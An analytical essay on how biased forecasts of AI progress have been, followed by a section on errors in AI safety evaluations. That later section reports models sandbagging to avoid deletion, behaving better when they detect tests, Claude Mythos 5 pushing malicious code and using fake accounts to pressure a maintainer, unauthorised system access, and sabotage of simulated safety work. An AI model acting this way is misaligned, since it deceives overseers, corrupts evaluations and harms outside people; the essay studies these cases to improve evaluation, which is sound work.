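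In the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists four AI results to which superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

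Subtracting these probabilities from 100% would exaggerate the bias, because even unbiased forecasters give events that happen an average probability below 100%. The direction of the bias is still clear, because unbiased forecasters should see surprisingly low results about as often as surprisingly high ones, and all four of these results were surprisingly high.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate technological progress.

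The largest of the later exercises is AI Digest's survey, in which 421 people forecast AI capabilities at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported the survey's full benchmark results as follows:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
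| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

The mean signed error over the four benchmarks scored as percentages is about −6.6 points, or −2.1 without Cybench. The −2.1 figure uses an OSWorld outcome of 72.6%, which Epoch AI corrected from 66.3%. With the original outcome, the mean signed error without Cybench is almost exactly zero.

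Some respondents had underestimated scores on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might bring scrutiny. They misjudged corporate behaviour more than technology, so their error is no reason to raise forecasts of AI performance in mathematics or office work.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The two groups were made up of much the same sort of people and answered within weeks of each other.

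Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is fairly good calibration. For the revenue of AI companies, only 58% did.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the signed error was −$14.4 billion and the forecast was 53% of the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give nearly $22 billion from a start of $6.4 billion, so the out-of-date number may explain about 40% of the error. The rest is a real underestimate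 of growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

Other forecasters who expected rapid progress erred less on revenue, or in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put a leading company's revenue at $18 billion when OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched annualised revenue of around $100 billion. A scorecard of the essay two years later, also called *Situational Awareness*, found that actual revenue was meaningfully lower.

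The survey and *AI 2027* agreed more about public concern. The survey's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to only 0.625%, so the forecast was about 1.4 points too high. Public salience was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, according to the latest grading by its publisher, the AI Futures Project. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project also worked on the survey and the respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents and forecasters who think constantly about AI may well overestimate how much other people think about it.

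Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened, and the average stated probability was 52%, so the measured bias is −48 points, but three decisions by one company are far too few to establish a systematic bias. The median respondent correctly considered the first two rises more likely than not. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

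The biological forecast is the most interesting miss because respondents gave their reasons. Many doubted that a model could devise a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. They also doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training, and that kind of help was enough for a high rating. OpenAI raised the rating, but this doesn't prove that its models can give that help. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what AI can do in biology.

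### Exams and practical help

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top-performing team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio tested o3 and found that it already matched such a team. Those forecasts were at least five years too late, and many participants were evidently wrong about existing models as well as future ones.

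A laboratory trial gave the opposite result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

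| Group of novices | Median forecast | Superforecasters | Virologists | Outcome | Signed error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% | +5.4 |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% | +21.8 |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The results work out to about five successes with the internet alone and four with language models, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But a true success rate near 27% would have produced about 20 successes in the language-model group, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

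Epoch AI treated the survey's low forecast for biological risk and the virology test as two cases of people underestimating "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. The laboratory trial suggests that the two should be treated separately, because a model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist without enabling a novice to do the experiment. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to raise its rating for later models.

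Programmers made a similar error about their own work. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR took 246 tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After finishing, they still thought AI had cut the time by 20%.

The error may have been short-lived. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the original study, AI appeared to cut the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers refused to give up AI, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks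 they didn't want to do without it. If the figure for the returning developers is about right, the original forecast of 24% was only about a year early. In that case, an auditor who published the error of +43 points in 2025 would have been warning readers about forecasts that were already becoming more accurate as the tools improved.

The outcomes are also getting harder to measure. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, METR's trial was finding that AI slowed work down, although the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. Asking the same people again in 2027 would check the forecast only against another opinion. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement,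 gave the lowest answers of any group surveyed.

### Scenarios and dates

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The forecast was 10.5 points too high, and the expected improvement was about five times the actual one.

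The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors thought was too many. Every method gives less than 100%, so the scenario was too fast by all of them.

It can be hard to establish what a forecast was, as the scenario's prediction for time horizons shows. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The central path in the statistical model behind the scenario was almost exactly right, since actual progress was 1.04 times as fast. But the published graph contained a mistake, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the line on it. An outside auditor would probably have scored the published line.

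In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also stopped counting some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the large SWE-Bench error. The higher figure therefore reflects a mix of faster progress and a different set of questions. The project disclosed the change and called it minor. It may be, but readers would not have to judge that themselves if the rules for which predictions to count had been fixed in advance.

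A scenario is also a poor guide to its authors' bias, because it isn't necessarily what they thought most likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when writing began. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Scoring Lifland by the scenario would count an error in someone else's forecast as Lifland's.

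Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Automated coding here means that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The main reason for the earlier dates was faster growth in time horizons, which Kokotajlo now thought were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

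Revisions are useful because readers can see them long before the event. If a source's dates kept moving earlier, readers could predict the next move and make it in advance, which would be a sign of bias. A reversal like this one gives them no such pattern to use. But it also means that a correction based on the 2025 record would have gone in the wrong direction in 2026. Someone who knew that *AI 2027* had forecast faster progress than occurred would have moved the AI Futures Project's dates later just before the project moved them earlier. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in August.

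Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January about tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026. Cotra gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. Cotra scored the predictions as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

AI progress was furthest ahead of the forecasts in mathematics. Several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas no model had solved the hardest problem the year before. The harder prediction, that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, was given only a 20% chance. Over the summer, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra judged the prediction beaten "in spirit", but some readers objected that AI still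 couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra couldn't find a documented case of AI planning even a child's birthday party from start to finish.

Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the forecast probabilities suggest that progress was slightly ahead of schedule at most. Together they implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, with more than a third of the year left, it had completed three or four: two clearly, a simple computer game probably, and the mathematics paper in spirit. The impression of a large underestimate comes mainly from mathematics and from a separate forecast of time horizons, which already looked too low by early March.

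### Whether the errors share a sign

The table below compares the main forecasting exercises. The last column shows whether the forecasters underestimated or overestimated AI capabilities.

| Forecasters | Made in | Quantities scored | Signed error | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 Hypermind users | 2021 | 4 benchmarks | −11.6 points on average | Too little |
| 169 tournament participants | 2022 | 4 AI results | All four unexpectedly high | Too little |
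| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | 4 percentage-scale benchmarks | −6.6 points on average | Slightly too little |
| The same respondents | | Revenue | −$14.4 billion | Too little |
| 68 experts and forecasters | By early 2025 | Date of matching virologists on a test | At least +5 years | Too little |
| 16 programmers | Early 2025 | Time saved | +43 points | Too much |
| 77 experts and forecasters | 2025 | Novices' success with AI | +21.8 points | Too much |
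| Authors of *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 15 quantities | Reality at 65% of the forecast pace | Too much |

Forecasts about written tests mostly erred in the same direction. Forecasters who were not AI specialists repeatedly expected too little, and some of their worst misses were in mathematics. Both trials of practical help found that people expected too much, but two trials of models from 2025 are weak evidence for a general rule. For revenue and dates, the direction of the error depends on who made the forecast. Tournament participants expected the Olympiad gold medal later than it came, while *AI 2027* predicted several things too early.

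The table also contains fewer independent surprises than it appears to. The same general improvement in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and the virology test, so anyone who didn't foresee it was likely to be wrong about all three.

The benchmark error has shrunk since 2021, from −11.6 to −6.6, which reflects both learning by some forecasters and a change in who was forecasting. One tournament participant in 2022 cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The survey's respondents had chosen to take part and followed AI closely, and most had worked or studied in the field. Only a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly could separate the two effects.

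The correction can be tested in the same way as the Soviet ones. If a reader had used the 2022 result to add 11.6 points to each of the survey's four percentage forecasts, the average miss would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8, and the mean signed error would have gone from −6.6 to +5.1. The correction would have improved the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts, but it would have raised the SWE-Bench forecast to nearly 100% and turned an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast into one 11 points too high.

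Not every public record would reveal a bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is more accountability than most commentators accept, but a count of misses doesn't show whether the predictions tended to be too high or too low.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped its tournament would help settle whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. If the participants who were most accurate on questions about 2024 also gave high estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, for example, that would be some reason to take high estimates more seriously. But the institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero.

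Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 scored about the same on benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a difference that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

Skill at short-run forecasting may still be useful for long-run questions despite these results. The tournament had only 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved. Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Scores on such questions are a noisy measure of judgment about AI, and that noise would hide a real but moderate correlation.

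Another, more basic reason to expect little connection is that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is over how well benchmarks track progress toward machines that can do every job. Both could forecast benchmarks perfectly, and one could still be wrong by decades about when such machines will arrive.

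A bias record therefore shouldn't use errors in benchmark forecasts to correct a forecast of catastrophe. If a forecaster's benchmark predictions run 10 points low, their 2% estimate of the chance of disaster isn't necessarily too low, and there is no way to convert the first error into the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away, but treats extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

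A forecaster's record on AI capabilities can be relevant to a risk forecast if the forecaster has said beforehand how the risk depends on those capabilities. In the institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. AI had already matched them, so by their own reasoning the experts had reason to correct their error about the test by raising their risk estimate fivefold.

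The laboratory trial had the opposite effect. Parry and colleagues went back to the forecasters after the results were known, and 65 of the 77 replied. Twenty-six had lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So one error about AI and biology was a reason to raise the estimated risk, and the other was a reason to lower it. A single figure for "bias in biological forecasts" would have hidden this disagreement, which is about whether written tests or laboratory work better indicates danger.

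The experts could be wrong about the link, and no near-term outcome has tested it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the conclusions of a workshop, leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack. The laboratory forecasts are some of the only evidence on a question of this kind. In those forecasts, the superforecasters' estimates were too high but more accurate than the specialists' estimates.

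### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. A system from Cassi AI ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

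This came sooner than most people expected. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, had asked in a wave published in February when AI would beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench. The median answers were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Parity falls short of beating the score, so none of these forecasts has a final error yet, but the public's date in particular looks much too late. Superforecasters had been the most sceptical group about MATH and the Olympiad but were the least sceptical here. Many of them thought the milestone would mean little, because the benchmark favours machines.

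Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial stake, but its objections in *Not So Fast* (2026) are substantial. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute compares the scores using a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Many questions concern prices, weather or sport, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn, which would address the objection that the human score is old but would not address the lack of teamwork.

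Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none reliably beat the market price it started from, including the human superforecasters' median and the Cassi system, which both came close. A system that repeats the market's price inherits the market's bias, so a record of the system's past bias will mostly describe the market.

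Other contests also suggest that AI and human forecasters are close in skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI system came third. The article's guess is that AI systems are very slightly better in finance and humans in everything else.

A machine can build up a record much faster than human forecasters can, whichever is more accurate. The institute's tournament took about three years to produce 38 scored questions, while a new system on ForecastBench typically has at least 225 resolved within about ten days. Errors on those questions aren't independent, because the questions share the same news and market movements. If they were, 225 would be more than enough to detect a modest bias. But a machine can go on answering for months at little cost.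 The builders of these systems already use such records. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, found it worthwhile to adjust a system's probabilities for past miscalibration after the system has produced them, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts.

A forecasting system can build a track record quickly only on questions that resolve quickly. Such a record shows little about how the system would err on a forecast of AI in 2035, which more computing cannot resolve early. Researchers also hope to use language models to estimate risk because experts are scarce, and the workshop's participants found it promising that the models' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But estimates can correlate highly with expert estimates and still be biased. If every expert estimate were twice the true figure and a model reproduced them all exactly, the correlation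 would be perfect and the model's estimates would also be twice the true figure.

The forecaster also changes with every new version of the model. A company could rebuild the record immediately by running the new version on old questions, but that version may have learned the outcomes during training, in which case its answers would come partly from memory.

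## The record of AI safety evaluations

Errors in safety evaluations are much harder to measure than errors in benchmark forecasts, because a forecast can be checked once someone reports the score, and a safety evaluation has no equivalent date. Even so, evaluators revised a number of their results in 2025 and 2026, and researchers have measured several kinds of error directly. Some errors make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, but people are far more likely to discover the first kind.

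### What an evaluation estimates

An evaluator runs a model on a limited set of tasks, with particular tools and a fixed budget, and judges what the model could do for a determined user or how it would behave over millions of conversations. That judgment is an estimate that goes well beyond the test, and it can err in either direction. An auditor has to decide what counts as the outcome before measuring the error.

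One way to check a safety evaluation is to compare its score with a later test of the same model that uses better elicitation, meaning more effort to get the model to show the most it can do. This is practical, but the auditor has to define the outcome carefully. If the outcome is the highest score anyone ever gets from the model, no earlier score can exceed it, and every evaluator will seem to have underestimated. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the later test's tools and budget in advance, so that its score can come out lower as well as higher.

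A model's behaviour in use is closer to what people care about. But most evaluations can't be checked against it, because developers often add safeguards after a worrying test and serious harm is rare.

Evaluations are easiest to score when the organisers of a test create the outcome themselves. They train some models to have a hidden property, such as a skill the models don't show when tested, and mix these with ordinary models. The organisers know which models have the property, so they can count how many of them evaluators miss and how many ordinary models evaluators wrongly flag. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced that it had used an "auditing game" of this kind to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

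Suppose evaluators examine ten sandbagging models and ten honest ones, and flag eight of the sandbaggers and three of the honest models. Their method misses 20% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 30% of honest models. Ordinary evaluations almost never produce both error rates. Such tests are weak in one respect, because a property that people train into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

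### Errors that understate capability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a small case, which METR measured when it changed the software it uses to run its tests. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better with the old software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, and o3's was 94 minutes with the old and 78 with the new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do better with the new software, though that difference could be noise. On a larger set of tasks, the gaps almost vanished. No single correction for weak elicitation would have suited all these models.

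A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on six physics benchmarks. On a corrected version of one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved 79% of the problems in an average attempt, and 91% at least once in four attempts. Someone misusing a model can try again, so the average understates what they could get from it, provided they can recognise a right answer.

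Wrong answer keys also make evaluations understate capability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several that it had solved. The experts who wrote those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

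This error grows as models improve. If a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, then

measured score = true score × (1 − share of keys that are wrong)

With 10% of the answer keys wrong, a model that can solve 20% of the problems scores 18%, and one that can solve 95% scores 85.5%. The scores are too low by 2 and 9.5 points, respectively. An auditor who measured the bias on the weaker model would correct the stronger model's score by far too little.

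Ansari and colleagues found much larger errors in established benchmarks. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P ÷ 3√6 because the answer key had the equivalent √6P ÷ 18. Across three benchmarks drawn from public sources, physicists examined 152 cases that graders had marked wrong and found the model at fault in only four. After they repaired 29 of the 50 questions in a benchmark of condensed matter theory and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. These benchmarks don't test safety, but a biology or hacking test with the same defects could clear a model that should have triggered safeguards.

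A model can also hide its ability, which is known as sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which o3 found a note saying that models with high chemistry scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The case shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

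Testers of the most advanced models are also short of time and money because of the pace of development and soaring computing costs, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Rushed tests are likely to involve weaker elicitation, so this pressure probably makes scores too low more often than too high.

### Errors that overstate capability

A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. This problem, called contamination, makes the model look more capable than it is. When METR (2026) recalculated time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models changed by only 5 to 10%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is a possible sign of contamination.

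If contamination were the cause, the original figure would have been 67% too high. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the difference came almost entirely from a few machine learning optimisation tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on this kind of task elsewhere. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate. So even after a careful comparison, an auditor might not know whether to record a large error or none.

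Chandra and colleagues found that most agents did about as well without web search as with it, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. That knowledge would also help users, so it doesn't bias the test. The results would be biased if a model had memorised the answers to the test problems. Using unpublished problems makes this less likely, but some of the experts had solved their problems with help from AI tools, so leaks remain possible.

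Evaluations with tidy tasks overstate how useful a model is in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when their work is scored holistically instead of automatically. The gap between test performance and practical usefulness can be large, as the differing results of the virology test and Active Site's laboratory trial showed.

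Estimates of how long tasks take people can bias the results in the same direction. Only five of METR's 31 longest tasks have times from people who completed them, and researchers estimated the rest. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are usually too long, so a model that completes those tasks gets too much credit. METR roughly calculates that removing this noise would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

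*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the bias runs in the opposite direction. Because human experts also fail at long tasks, the article measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as they are. By that measure, time horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The two measures differ in what they capture, so a bias record for time horizons would have to specify which one it was scoring.

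### Test awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which would lead evaluators to underestimate misbehaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear benign until it is released.

For its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a set of automated behaviour tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. A bias record would need to show whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, and by how much, but Cheema objects that the report gives almost no indication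 of either.

Researchers can measure how test awareness changes a model's behavior by telling the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence saying this to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls tentative, compares the models on a single artificial task.

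Even the 34% may understate how often the model cheats in real use, because the model may have suspected a test without being told. If it suspected one in 40% of the ordinary runs and cheated in only 7% of those, it must have cheated in about 52% of the others to reach 34% overall. The test would then have understated its cheating by about 18 points. The 40% is invented, but an evaluator who measured the actual share could publish a corrected figure beside the raw one.

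Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, models acted against real people outside the tests. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

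Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes this might behave worse in a test than in use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The belief may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real. This is sensible while nobody can tell which explanation is right.

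Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the evaluations became more biased while the results appeared to improve.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) places a model as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, gives it opportunities to sabotage safety work, and checks whether it can tell the simulation from real use. UK AISI found that the simulation substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. In a later round of these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage that was already under way, while Claude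 Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. UK AISI advised interpreting these results cautiously, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

Models' awareness of being tested may also become harder to detect. Evaluators often learn that a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that, in AISI's pre-release testing, many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour were weakening. If fewer models mention being tested, it could therefore be only because they have stopped writing their suspicions down.

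### Published revisions and their direction

METR's changes to its time horizons are among the best-documented revisions of evaluation results. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons using a larger set of tasks, some of which it had fixed, and published the old and new figures side by side for seven models. In the last column, the new figure serves as the outcome.

| Model | First estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | Error of the first estimate |
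|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | +54% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | +136% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | −7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | −22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | −15% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | −36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | −10% |

The seven first estimates were only about 4% too high by the average log ratio. But this average combines large overestimates of the horizons of two old models with underestimates of about 19% for five newer ones. A reader judging a new model in January would have needed the 19% figure. METR doesn't regard all of these differences as errors, because it thinks the new tasks measure a slightly different quantity. The estimates are also very uncertain. The new range for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes.

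METR's next revision, in March, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the previous estimates had been up to 25% too high. It corrected a statistical mistake that had flattened the curves METR fits to each model's results. The mistake had tended to make the horizons of weak models too low. Someone who had seen the January revisions and raised METR's later estimates to allow for past underestimation would have made the overestimates for recent models worse.

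Oddly, in the same analysis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes lowers its estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine. Better performance on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner. METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long.

Two of AISI's estimates were too reassuring about the pace of AI progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded even that pace. AISI also predicted in May how overseers might lose the ability to monitor AI systems, and Taylor and colleagues reported in December that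 some of the changes had come faster than they anticipated.

Anthropic's count of its security incidents also rose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Such a count is much more likely to rise than to fall, because a wider search can add cases, while the count falls only if an earlier case turns out to be mistaken. UK AISI describes its count of cheating in tests as a lower bound for a similar reason.

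Developers' danger ratings are harder to score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. An auditor can check a precautionary rating like this only if the developer also publishes the level it thinks most likely. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability is easier to score because further testing confirmed the company's initial suspicion.

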